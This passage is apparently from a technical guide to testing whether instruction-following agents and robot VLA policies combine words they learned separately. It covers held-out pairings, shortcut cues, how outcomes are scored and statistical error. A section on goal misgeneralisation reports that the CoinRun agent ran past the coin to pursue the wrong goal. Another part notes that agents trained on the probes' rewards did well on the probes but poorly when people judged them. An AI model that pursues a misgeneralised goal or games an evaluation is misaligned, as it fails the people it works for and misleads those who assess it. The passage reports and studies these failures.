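Agents succeeded in both conditions. Hermann and colleagues report the results as learning curves, without final scores in the text. Surprisingly, the agents generalised after fewer training episodes in the decomposition condition, where they never heard a word by itself. Hermann and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in a two-word instruction, from which the agent learns about a colour and a shape at once. The curves average the best five of 16 training runs with different settings, so they show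 what this kind of agent can achieve rather than what a typical run achieves.

The decomposition condition is also the cleaner test. According to its description, the composition condition excluded withheld pairs only as distractors during training, so a red ladder could have been the target when the instruction was just "ladder". This could not happen in the decomposition condition, which had no single-word instructions.

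#### How many pairs were withheld

The paper is inconsistent about how many pairs the agents did not train on. Its appendix lists 40 shapes and 13 colours, which make 520 pairs. According to the text, training used every pair except those containing one of five shapes (ice lolly, ladder, mug, pencil and suitcase) or one of four colours (red, magenta, grey and purple). Taken literally, this excludes 5 × 13 + 4 × 40 − 5 × 4 = 205 pairs, or 39%. If the exclusion covers only pairs that combine one of these shapes with one of these colours, it removes 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, or 4%. The caption under the learning curves gives the share as about 10%.

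The appendix does not list the test pairs, but there are almost certainly 20. If 205 pairs had been missing, agents in the decomposition condition would never have encountered the words "red" or "ladder" and could not have learned what they meant. The caption also gives "blue ladder" as a training pair, which it could not be if 205 pairs had been missing.

The 10% figure may be based on a smaller set of shapes. All five withheld shapes are among the first 16 in the appendix, which seem to be the 16 resizable shapes that Hermann and colleagues used in another experiment. With those 16 shapes and 13 colours, 20 withheld pairs would be 9.6% of the total.

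#### Blocking both shortcuts at once

Drawing both objects from the withheld pairs prevents an agent from finding the target by elimination, but it may still often choose correctly by understanding only one of the two words. If the distractor is chosen at random from the other 19 withheld pairs, it shares the target's colour in 4 of 19 cases and its shape in 3. An agent that understands only colours would score 89%, and one that understands only shapes would score 92%. Hermann and colleagues describe no further rule for choosing the distractor, so only a score clearly above 92% would show that their agent used both words.

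Two of their other tests avoid this problem. In one, the instruction was "larger" or "smaller", and the room contained two objects of the same shape but different sizes. An agent that ignored the instruction could do no better than 50%. After training on ten shapes, the agent was almost perfect on five others. In a similar test with "lighter" and "darker", it trained on seven colours and did clearly better than chance on four new ones, but not perfectly. Strictly speaking, these are tests of new shapes and colours rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

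To block both shortcuts, the distractor has to be a withheld pair that shares a word with the target. Withholding one pair from each row and column of the colour-shape grid gives an ideal element divergence of 0, but no two withheld pairs then share a colour or shape, so an agent that understands only one word scores 100% when both objects are withheld pairs. A corner split provides suitable distractors because it withholds every pairing of certain colours and shapes. Withholding three pairs from each row and column also works.

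The table shows the expected scores of four agents that cannot combine words, when the target is a withheld pair.

| Distractors in the room | Understands only colours | Understands only shapes | Knows only whole phrases | Ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, drawn at random from all other pairs | 95% | 95% | close to 100% | 50% |
| One familiar pair with the target's colour | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
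| One familiar pair, with the target's colour or shape equally often | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| One withheld pair, with the target's colour or shape equally often | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Three withheld pairs, so that the room has two colours in each of two shapes | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If the designer withholds only one combination, such as the orange duck, there is no other withheld combination to use as a distractor. One solution is to add partly new distractors, such as an orange toy in a shape absent from training and a duck in a colour absent from training, so that the orange duck is not the only unfamiliar object.

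### When the place or the scene gives the answer away

Distractors are no use if something else in the room reveals the target. If the mug always stands by the window in training, an agent can make no mistakes there by treating "mug" as the name of that spot, without recognising a mug. If a scene always comes with the same task, an agent can do equally well in training while ignoring the words completely.

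*Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation* contains an extreme example, using a network that describes a robot arm's actions rather than following instructions. A typical description is "push right yellow banana". In the simplest version, the arm pushed each of four differently coloured objects in only one direction during training. The network described about 95% of these actions correctly but 0% when the arm pushed the objects the other way, even though its input included the arm's joint angles. This is probably because the object alone had always been enough to predict the direction. When each object came in six colours and only one of those colours had a direction missing from training, the network described 63% of the withheld combinations correctly.

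Adding a second object to this more varied scene reduced accuracy on untrained combinations from 63% to about 10%. Accuracy on new examples of the training combinations also fell, from 85% to 41%, so a failure to combine explains only part of the drop. With two objects in view, the network had to identify which one the arm was pushing before it could describe anything.

Large robot datasets can create the same problem by accident. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many projects, each typically with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In the selection they analysed, most of the 27 sub-datasets had fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks overall occurred in more than one sub-dataset. When they told three policies trained on this collection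 to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead went for a coke can, which belongs to a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues trace such shortcuts to two causes: too little variety within each sub-dataset and too large a difference between them. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v something that should not matter, such as the camera's viewpoint. They measure how strongly the two are linked across the whole dataset with normalised mutual information:

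Ī(u, v) = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here H is the entropy, which measures in bits how varied something is, and I(u, v) is how many bits knowing one of the two reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the viewpoint says nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and in which task and viewpoint are independent, the formula becomes:

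Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies in both sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so a policy can choose the task from the viewpoint alone. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 bits and Ī falls to ⅓. The policy can still infer the sub-dataset from the viewpoint, but it needs another cue to identify which of the four tasks to do.

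For overlapping sub-datasets, Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on Ī that falls to 0 when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. This limit is valid only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are about equally common in both. Suppose one sub-dataset uses viewpoint A in 90% of its episodes and task C in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. The limit is 0, but 82% of the viewpoint A episodes in the combined data are about task C. A few shared examples are therefore not enough to remove a shortcut.

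#### Experiments with viewpoints

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. In each task, the arm must put a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction says where the bowl is, for example in the top drawer. The training data had two halves, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera viewpoints. The researchers then tested bowl positions from one half with camera viewpoints from the other.

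The researchers tested three policies: one with no language input, a small VLA, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When there was little variety within each half or the two halves were far apart, the policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded. As the researchers widened the range of viewpoints in each half or moved the two ranges closer together, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one. Adding more bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one without language.

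More variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint, the small VLA's success fell to zero, because the viewpoint again identified the task.

These simulated tests provide little evidence of whether the policies used the words. The researchers removed the second bowl that LIBERO normally includes to accommodate the policy that took no language input, so a policy could succeed by finding the only bowl in view.

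Their experiment with a real arm is closer to a test of instructions, because two bags were always on the table. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all from the right camera. When they then gave each instruction with the other camera, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials. People who watched the videos also scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly did the task it had been trained on with that camera, 0.5 if this was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6.

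The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, although π0 had still never received either original instruction with the other camera. Using a program to generate images of the original demonstrations from the other viewpoint helped less, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% may be due to chance, but the improvement from 20% to 75% is much less likely to be.

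### Checks to run

A designer can find many of these problems before training an agent. The simulator's game engine stores every object's colour, shape and position, so a short program can imitate an agent that uses only colour or one that always goes to the nearest object. If such a program scores well in the test rooms, the designer needs to change them.

#### An agent without language

Programs like these catch only the shortcuts the designer has thought of. To look for others, the designer can train a second agent on the same data without the instructions and test it in the same rooms. If it does better than random guessing, something other than the instructions reveals the answer.

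*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* includes an agent of this kind, which learned by plain imitation without language. In the Position test, where the instruction was to put one object near another, it succeeded in 12% of episodes. An agent that learned the same way but with language succeeded in 14%, which is hardly evidence that it understood the instructions. The team's best agent reached 37%, but it was also trained with extra methods. The effect of language is somewhat clearer in the Lift test, where the two plain imitation agents scored 4% without it and 13% with it.

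#### An agent without vision

Testing a blind agent, which receives the words but no images, shows how much an agent can achieve from the wording alone. This check matters most when the agent has to answer questions. The DeepMind team's blind agent never lifted the right object, but it answered 28% of the counting questions correctly, the same as their best agent. Most of the correct answers were zero, one or two, so an agent could do fairly well by guessing a common number. On questions about whether an object was in the room, the blind agent scored 56%, which is close to chance because about half the answers were "yes". The best agent scored 72% on these questions, which is less impressive than it first appears. Its 57% on colour questions is more convincing, because the blind agent scored only 14%.

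#### A swapped instruction in the same room

Training an agent without language shows how much the rooms reveal about the correct answer, but not whether the main agent uses those cues. Running the main agent twice with the same room, objects and starting position, but naming a different object each time, tests this. An agent that ignores the instruction will do the same thing both times, so it can be right at most once. This is a better test than deleting the instruction, because an agent that has never received an empty instruction may fail just because the input is unfamiliar.

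An agent should pass a room only if it follows every instruction. In a room with four withheld pairs, an agent that ignores the words still gets one of the four instructions right, and an agent that understands only colours gets two right on average.

Swapping which of two objects the instruction names does not detect elimination if one of the objects is familiar. Suppose an agent has memorised "red mug" but never trained on "red ball". It will go to the mug when it hears "red mug" and, by elimination, to the ball when it hears "red ball", so it passes both times. Both objects therefore have to be combinations withheld from training.

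## Scoring the choice of object apart from the skill

An agent can fail in two ways even in a room where only the full combination identifies the target. If it is told to lift a red ball, it may pick up a red mug instead, or it may go to the ball but knock it under the bed. Only the first failure is evidence that it cannot combine "red" with "ball", but a single success rate does not distinguish between the two.

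### Two failures behind one score

An agent has to reach an object before it can lift it, so its success rate is the product of two other rates:

P(success) = P(reaching the right object) × P(success once there)

Suppose two agents each take 100 tests in rooms with one target and one distractor, and both score 40%. Agent A reaches the target in 50 tests and lifts it in 40 of them. Agent B reaches the target in all 100 but lifts it in only 40.

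Agent A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Agent B: 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4

Agent A chooses objects no better than an agent that ignores the instruction. Agent B always chooses the right object but grasps poorly. With practice at grasping, agent B could reach 100% success, while agent A would never get past 50%. ReGuide, a paper on pretrained robot policies, also separates the choice of object from the skill of handling it.

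If the designer has withheld a combination of colour and shape, the rate of reaching the right object tests it, but for a verb and an object the relevant rate can be how often the agent carries out the action. In Hill and colleagues' lifting test, for example, going to the helicopter was familiar and only lifting it was new.

The designer also has to define "reaching". If coming close to an object at any moment counts, an arm that sweeps across the whole table reaches every object on it. Recording the first object the agent touches or lifts avoids this. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used a similar measure, checking whether the first object the agent lifted was the one a person had lifted in the same episode.

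### Five objects on a simulated table

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, built a test around this distinction. A simulated robot arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction is to grasp one of them. They report three measures, each over 100 test episodes:

- Success: the arm has grasped the named object at the end of the episode.
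- Grasp-anything: the arm grasps at least one object at some point, whether or not it is the right one.
- Reach: the gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object.

Object placement has four levels of variability. At the first three, each object is placed within its own 4 × 6 cm ("small jitter"), 8 × 12 cm ("medium jitter") or 12 × 16 cm ("large jitter") region of the table. At the fourth, "full random", an object can be anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area. Small jitter is close to the LIBERO benchmark, whose regions are 2 to 5 cm wide.

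To get enough demonstrations, the researchers first trained reinforcement-learning agents that received the exact positions of the objects instead of images. They recorded up to 100,000 of these agents' successful grasps and used the recordings to train two VLAs, SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion). They tried several training settings and report the best result for each condition. The table gives percentages, and an arrow shows the change when they added demonstrations.

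| Policy | Placement | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small jitter | similar to LIBERO | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 500 → 1,000 | 37 → 42 | 48 → 54 | 93 → 100 |
| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 1,000 → 5,000 | 41 → 48 | 50 → 55 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolVLA | Full random | 10,000 → 100,000 | 2 → 1 | 12 → 10 | 4 → 4 |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 1,000 → 5,000 | 10 → 18 | 11 → 22 | 60 → 67 |
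| π0.5 | Full random | 10,000 → 100,000 | 4 → 6 | 13 → 15 | 11 → 16 |

When jitter increased from small to medium, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 90% to 37%, but it still ended near the right object in 93% of episodes. It succeeded in 40% of those episodes (37/93), compared with 90% with small jitter. In most of the failures at medium jitter, SmolVLA reached the right object but fumbled the task.

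SmolVLA could have got its high reach scores without recognising the objects, by treating each object's name as the name of a region. In small jitter, no point in a region is more than 3.6 cm from the centre, so an arm that went to the centre without using the cameras would always count as reaching the object. In large jitter, that would work only about 41% of the time, so SmolVLA must have used its cameras to find the object within the region, but it still did not need to tell an apple from a mug.

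Full random placement removes this shortcut, and SmolVLA's reach fell to 4%. Ten times as many demonstrations made no difference. π0.5 gained a little from the extra data, but with 100,000 demonstrations it succeeded in only 6% of episodes.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to choose the right object. The full random results only partly support this. SmolVLA grasped any object in only 12% of those episodes. With a single object on the table, it reached the object in 38% of episodes and succeeded in 15%. That success rate is well above the 2% it scored with five objects, but it is still low for a task that required no choice. Difficulty choosing also doesn't fully explain the drop when the researchers added a second object. Picking one of the two at random should have halved the scores, to 19% and about 8%, but they fell to 4%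 and 2%.

### The held-out pairings

To test held-out combinations, the researchers placed objects in five regions with small jitter. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two during the test. The instruction does not mention the region, so "grasp the apple" is a familiar sentence. The new combination is in the scene, where an apple appears in a region that had held only other objects during training.

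| Pairings | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

Reaching the right object 2% of the time is much worse than chance, because an arm that went to one of the five objects at random would reach the right one 20% of the time. SmolVLA was probably going to the places where apples had been in training, rather than ignoring the word "apple".

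The arm still grasped something in 31% of the held-out episodes, but it ended near the named object in only two of them, so nearly all of these grasps must have been of other objects. The grasping skill also got worse, as the rate fell from 57%. Two episodes are too few to estimate how often the arm would grasp the right object after reaching it in a new region.

SmolVLA scored only 44% on training pairings in this version, compared with 90% when each object had a single region, so it had not mastered even the tasks it trained on. The fall in reach is better evidence than the fall in success because reach starts from 100%.

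That 100% may itself overstate the policy's ability. If every region held one object, there were 120 possible layouts, and only 12 or 13 of them fit the training rules, depending on which regions the researchers withheld. So SmolVLA could have learned each layout as a whole. The test would then have given it an unfamiliar layout as well as an unfamiliar pairing.

The researchers ran this test only on SmolVLA. π0.5 is eight times as large and did somewhat better with full random placement, so it might have done better on the new pairings too. The result shows that a policy can fail completely on new pairings in a setting close to a standard benchmark, but not how common this is among VLAs.

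### The right object, but a poor grasp

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found almost the opposite pattern. They tested policies on 50 simulated tasks, mostly of the form "put A on B". One group of tasks paired familiar objects in new ways, such as putting a carrot on a sponge. π0, fine-tuned on the same robot dataset, came close to the object it had to pick up in 93.4% of these trials, grasped it in 61.1% and completed the task in 39.6%. Success here is a product of three rates:

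0.934 (reaching) × 0.654 (grasping once there) × 0.648 (finishing once grasped) ≈ 0.396

On the benchmark's original tasks, the three rates were 0.990, 0.786 and 0.612. Grasping therefore accounts for most of the difference, although the two groups also contain different objects.

The scenes explain much of the contrast with SmolVLA's results. Most contained only the object to pick up and the object to put it on, so the arm rarely had a real choice. The arm also got credit for coming close to the right object at any moment. When the researchers added distractors and described the target indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, π0 approached the right object in 38.9% of trials and succeeded in 10.6%.

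### Deciding whether an episode succeeded

A person or a program has to decide whether the agent reached the right object and whether it completed the task. There are several ways to judge this, and they can give different results.

#### Engine state and scripted probes

In a simulator, a program can check which object the agent lifted. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes a strict version of this check for SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in games and research simulators. In many of the simulator tasks, the episode counts as a failure as soon as the agent interacts with a distractor, even if it might have completed the task later. Without this rule, an agent could pass by picking up every object in turn. The program should also record why each episode failed, so that wrong choices and fumbles are not counted together.

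Even with exact positions, the programmer has to define success. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) gives the example of lifting, where the programmer has to decide how high is high enough and whether that depends on the object. People scored below 100% on the Playroom's simple tasks partly because their idea of when they had finished did not always match the programmed criterion.

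A scripted probe combines a check of this kind with a templated instruction, such as "Pick up the X". In the Playroom, the probes ranked the main agents in much the same order as human raters did, but the imitation loss, which measures how badly an agent predicts the actions in human recordings, gave a different order. The two agents that had also practised in the room predicted human actions less well than two that learned by imitation alone, but they scored higher both on the probes and with the raters.

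The loss is misleading because it weights every time step equally. A person in the Playroom does nothing at most steps and may grasp an object only once. An agent that predicts all the idle steps but misses the grasp will have a low loss and still fail to pick up the object.

The scripted probes did less well in a later comparison of more agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* measured how closely each method's ranking of the agents matched the one from live sessions with people, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Predicting human actions scored 0.46 and the scripted probes scored 0.64. A third method, in which the agent takes over partway through a recorded episode and people then rate a video of what it does, scored 0.81.

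Probes also lose their value if agents train on them. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), agents trained on the probes' rewards did well on the probes but poorly when people gave the instructions and judged the results.

Neither finding is a strong objection to scripted checks for held-out combinations. The instruction to lift an orange duck is fixed, and it has a physical outcome that a program can check well. The probes did worse at predicting how an agent would handle whatever people chose to ask, which is a much broader question.

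#### Reading the screen

Commercial games do not usually give researchers access to the engine's data. For some of these games, the SIMA team used software that reads on-screen text, such as the message that appears when the player collects wood. This method requires few resources and no subjective judgment, but it detects only events that the game displays as text.

An agent can also trigger a message by accident. *SIMA 2* (2025) tightened the rules for the agent's successor. Where possible, the message has to stay on screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops when it has finished. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completing them.

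#### Human raters

People can judge almost any task from a video, but they are slow, expensive and not always right. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had several raters judge some of its episodes. When a human followed the instruction, 87.56% of ratings agreed with the majority. This figure slightly overstates agreement between raters, because each rating counts toward the majority it is compared with.

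*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters were close to 90% accurate on episodes with known answers. The team also reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures, and attributed 41 of them to the rating rather than the player. In 11 of these the rater had made a clear mistake, in 15 the rater had been strict about details such as a plant lying on its side, and 15 were ambiguous, often because of colours such as shades of pink.

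The SIMA 2 team collects five ratings for each video. If each rater were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because an ambiguous pink object can mislead all five raters.

The Playroom team also trained a neural network to predict the raters' verdicts. It was 82% accurate on human episodes but only 62% accurate on their best agent's episodes, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters averaged about 90% across human and agent episodes. The network is therefore too unreliable to judge single episodes.

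Raters who mark only success or failure cannot distinguish an agent that chose the wrong object from one that chose the right object but mishandled it. In a simulator, the engine can record which object the agent picked up, while people judge whether the agent did what the instruction asked.

### Completing the wrong task

An agent that does not reach the right object may have wandered aimlessly, or it may have competently carried out a different task. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes an agent that had to touch one of two candles with a pillow. It instead picked up the other candle and touched it to a cushion. Counting such episodes separately and recording which object the agent chose can show what went wrong. In the orange duck experiment, for instance, if the agent picked up a yellow duck, that would suggest it had followed "duck" and ignored "orange".

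A policy may grasp something even when the instruction names no target. *InstructMove* (2026) replaced the target's name with the word "object" in 100 scenes. π0.5 reached an object in all of them and lifted one in 66.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave VLAs new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene. π0.5 did the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Judged by the first figure alone, OpenVLA-OFT would seem to have almost no motor skill.

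The researchers then removed the old task's object from one set of scenes. Averaged over three policies, the rate of touching the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and overall success rose from 20% to 40%. Among trials where the policy touched the right object, success rose only from 51% to 62%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right object more often.

#### Goal misgeneralisation

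Safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new environment but pursuing the wrong goal, and contrasts it with capability failures, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They counted these episodes separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

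In another experiment, the agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent received no instruction, and both choices were consistent with its training. In a held-out combination test, by contrast, the instruction specifies the correct object.

Langosco and colleagues define the difference formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is following a fixed policy without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning its path is more probable under the first explanation. In a room full of objects, a practical substitute is to check whether the agent completes the task with the wrong object.

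*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any method of training, including imitation learning for robot policies. Its definition requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal, which excludes an arm that picks up an orange because it cannot tell oranges from apples. SmolVLA's failure on held-out pairings fits the definition better because it reliably reached the same objects in familiar places, but its weaker grasping means the skill carried over only partly.

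The distinction affects how to improve an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning helps an incompetent agent but can make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. Similarly, a better grip would make agent A in the two-object example pick up the wrong object more often. If it lifts 80% of the objects it reaches, it picks up the wrong one in 40 of its 100 tests, and a perfect grip would raise that to 50.

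## Comparing scores and allowing for chance

A success rate is hard to interpret on its own, even if the designer has scored choice and skill separately. If an agent lifts the red ball in 60% of tests, it may have failed the others because it had never trained on red balls, or because balls roll away from its gripper.

### Choosing the comparison

The strongest comparison is between two agents given the same test, one trained with the combination and one without. If the agent that trained on red balls lifts them in 65% of tests and the other agent does so in 60%, the lack of training on that combination accounts for the five-point difference, however hard balls are to lift. The orange duck experiment had this kind of matched control. Both agents should train on the same number of episodes, because otherwise the difference may come from the amount of data. One control agent, trained on every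 combination, is enough for any number of withheld combinations.

Alternatively, a designer can divide the test combinations into two halves and train two agents, leaving a different half out of each agent's training. Every combination is then new to one agent and familiar to the other. Averaged over both halves, the gap between new and familiar combinations can't come from one half being harder or one agent being better overall.

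Many studies instead compare an agent's score on held-out combinations with its score on different, familiar tasks. This needs only one agent, but it can't separate the effect of novelty from a difference in difficulty. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of trials on familiar LIBERO tasks and 39.0% on tasks with one factor changed. The policy is clearly less reliable on the changed tasks, but the scores don't show how much of the gap would close if it were trained on those tasks.

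The score also has to be compared with chance. In a room with four objects, an agent that ignores the instruction reaches the right one 25% of the time. If it lifts 80% of the objects it reaches, it lifts the right one 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the time by chance. Suppose the agent trained without the combination scores 50% and the control agent scores 80%. The first agent's advantage over chance is then (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 50% of the control's. The raw ratio, 50/80, overstates this as 63%.

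Agents can score near chance on held-out instructions because they have not mastered the training instructions, rather than because they cannot combine what they learned. In *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) used rooms with four possible targets, so guessing would give 25%. One group of agents averaged 24.8% on held-out instructions, but they had not mastered the training instructions either. A score well below chance is more informative, because the agent must be using the instruction wrongly. After Hill and colleagues trained an agent on "not" with only six objects, it chose correctly in 40% of tests with other objects, where guessing would give 50%.

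People's scores show how much room for improvement there is. In the Playroom, people got 73% on the colour questions, so an agent that scored 70% would be close to human performance. The people need the same camera view, controls and time limit as the agent. Their scores can't replace a control agent's, because researchers can't control whether a person has already seen an orange duck.

### Why the number of combinations matters most

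An agent may lift red balls almost every time and green mugs almost never. A designer who tests only one combination may happen to pick an easy or hard one, and running more episodes does not correct for that.

Suppose the designer picks K combinations at random and runs n episodes on each. Let pₖ be the agent's true success rate on combination k, and let these rates have mean μ and standard deviation τ. The score on one combination then has two sources of error:

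- The choice of combination contributes a variance of τ².
- The limited number of episodes contributes pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. The average of pₖ is μ and the average of pₖ² is μ² + τ², so pₖ(1 − pₖ) averages μ(1 − μ) − τ².

Averaging over K combinations divides both variances by K, which gives the standard error (SE) of the overall score:

SE² = τ²/K + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(K × n)

With a mean success rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 30 points, τ² is 0.09 and μ(1 − μ) − τ² is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. For 500 episodes in total:

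One combination, 500 episodes: SE = √(0.09/1 + 0.15/500) ≈ 0.30

20 combinations, 25 episodes each: SE = √(0.09/20 + 0.15/500) ≈ 0.07

The second term is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total number of episodes. The table shows other ways to divide the 500 episodes.

| Combinations | Episodes on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 30.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 13.5 points |
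| 20 | 25 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Many papers pool all the episodes and calculate the standard error as √(μ(1 − μ)/500), which is 2.2 points in every row. This formula is correct only in the last row, where every episode has its own combination. With 20 combinations, it gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points when the interval should be about ±14. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give π0.5 a score of 25.0% ± 6.0 on 200 trials from four tasks with a changed target object. If its success rate had a standard deviation of 30 points across such tasks, the standard error alone would be about 15 points.

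Language-model tests that sample several answers to each question have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that allow for such clusters. *evalci* (2026) presents software for these calculations and notes that the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

A designer doesn't need to know τ. Dividing the standard deviation of the K combinations' success rates by √K gives a standard error for the average that covers both sources of error. Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws K combinations from the tested ones, with replacement, and records how much the average changes. It tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few combinations. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, resampled eleven tasks and got an interval of 3.6 to 21.2 points for one difference between settings.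 A t-distribution, which allows for the small number of tasks, gave 0.9 to 21.9.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, applies this reasoning to unseen objects. It recommends at least 20 objects with five trials each for a rough check, and 93 objects for an interval of about ±10 points. The larger number allows for the worst case, in which the policy always succeeds on half the objects and always fails on the others. If success rates across combinations had a standard deviation of 30 points, about 37 combinations with 25 episodes each would give the same interval. The survey found 40 papers that state how many unseen objects they tested, and half of them used ten or fewer.

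Even these numbers may be too low for held-out combinations, because the formula treats the combinations as independent. A corner split with three colours and three shapes has nine test pairs, but if the agent's success depends mostly on colour, the designer has effectively sampled only three things. This adds uncertainty when the designer wants to draw conclusions about untested combinations. If the claim is only about orange ducks, 500 episodes with orange ducks are a good test. Comparing individual combinations also requires many episodes on each. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points for a task with ten trials and a success rate near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about single tasks.

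### Differences between training runs

Two agents can also differ because of luck in training. Each run may start from different random parameters and use the training data in a different order. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), researchers trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations and gave each resulting policy ten trials on a real arm. The four policies started the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 trials. Their errors in predicting actions from other demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so those errors did not indicate how much the policies would differ on the arm.

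Studies often train five agents per condition, which is enough to detect only large differences. Hill and colleagues' agents averaged 97% on held-out colour-shape pairs in a 3D room and 91% in a grid world. The standard deviations across the five runs in each condition were 4 and 8 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4²/5 + 8²/5) = 4 points. The difference would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. Hill and colleagues report p = 0.20 for the six-point difference, but this does not show that the two environments are equally good. An experiment would need nearly 20 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

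Running more test episodes does not reduce the error that comes from variation between training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of 3.6 points, even if each agent's score is measured exactly. A confidence interval based on a single trained agent does not include this variation.

### Testing both agents from the same starting states

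A ball behind the bed is harder to reach than one in the middle of the room. If two agents are tested in different rooms, one may score higher because its rooms were easier. The designer can avoid this by pairing the trials, so that both agents start in the same position with the same objects in the same places.

Rooms where both agents succeed or both fail then say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of rooms where only the first agent succeeds, c the number where only the second does, and n the total. The difference between their success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

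SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a modified version of π0.5 with the original on 10,030 paired episodes. In 661 of them only the modified policy succeeded, and in 484 only the original did, so the modified policy's success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher. The standard error of this difference is 0.34 points, but would have been 0.50 without pairing. An unpaired comparison would need about twice as many episodes to be as precise.

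The p-value for this gain is about 0.0000002. This is very strong evidence that one trained policy beats the other on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the training method is better, because another training run might give a different result. When the researchers repeated the training three times for one group of tasks, the method scored higher each time, but only one of the gains was statistically significant.

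Pairing takes more work with a real robot. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute laid an image of the desired scene over the live camera view so that the tester could put every object back in place. They tried all the policies in random order from one starting state before moving on to the next. The tester did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The team used 50 starting states per task on real robots and 200 in simulation.

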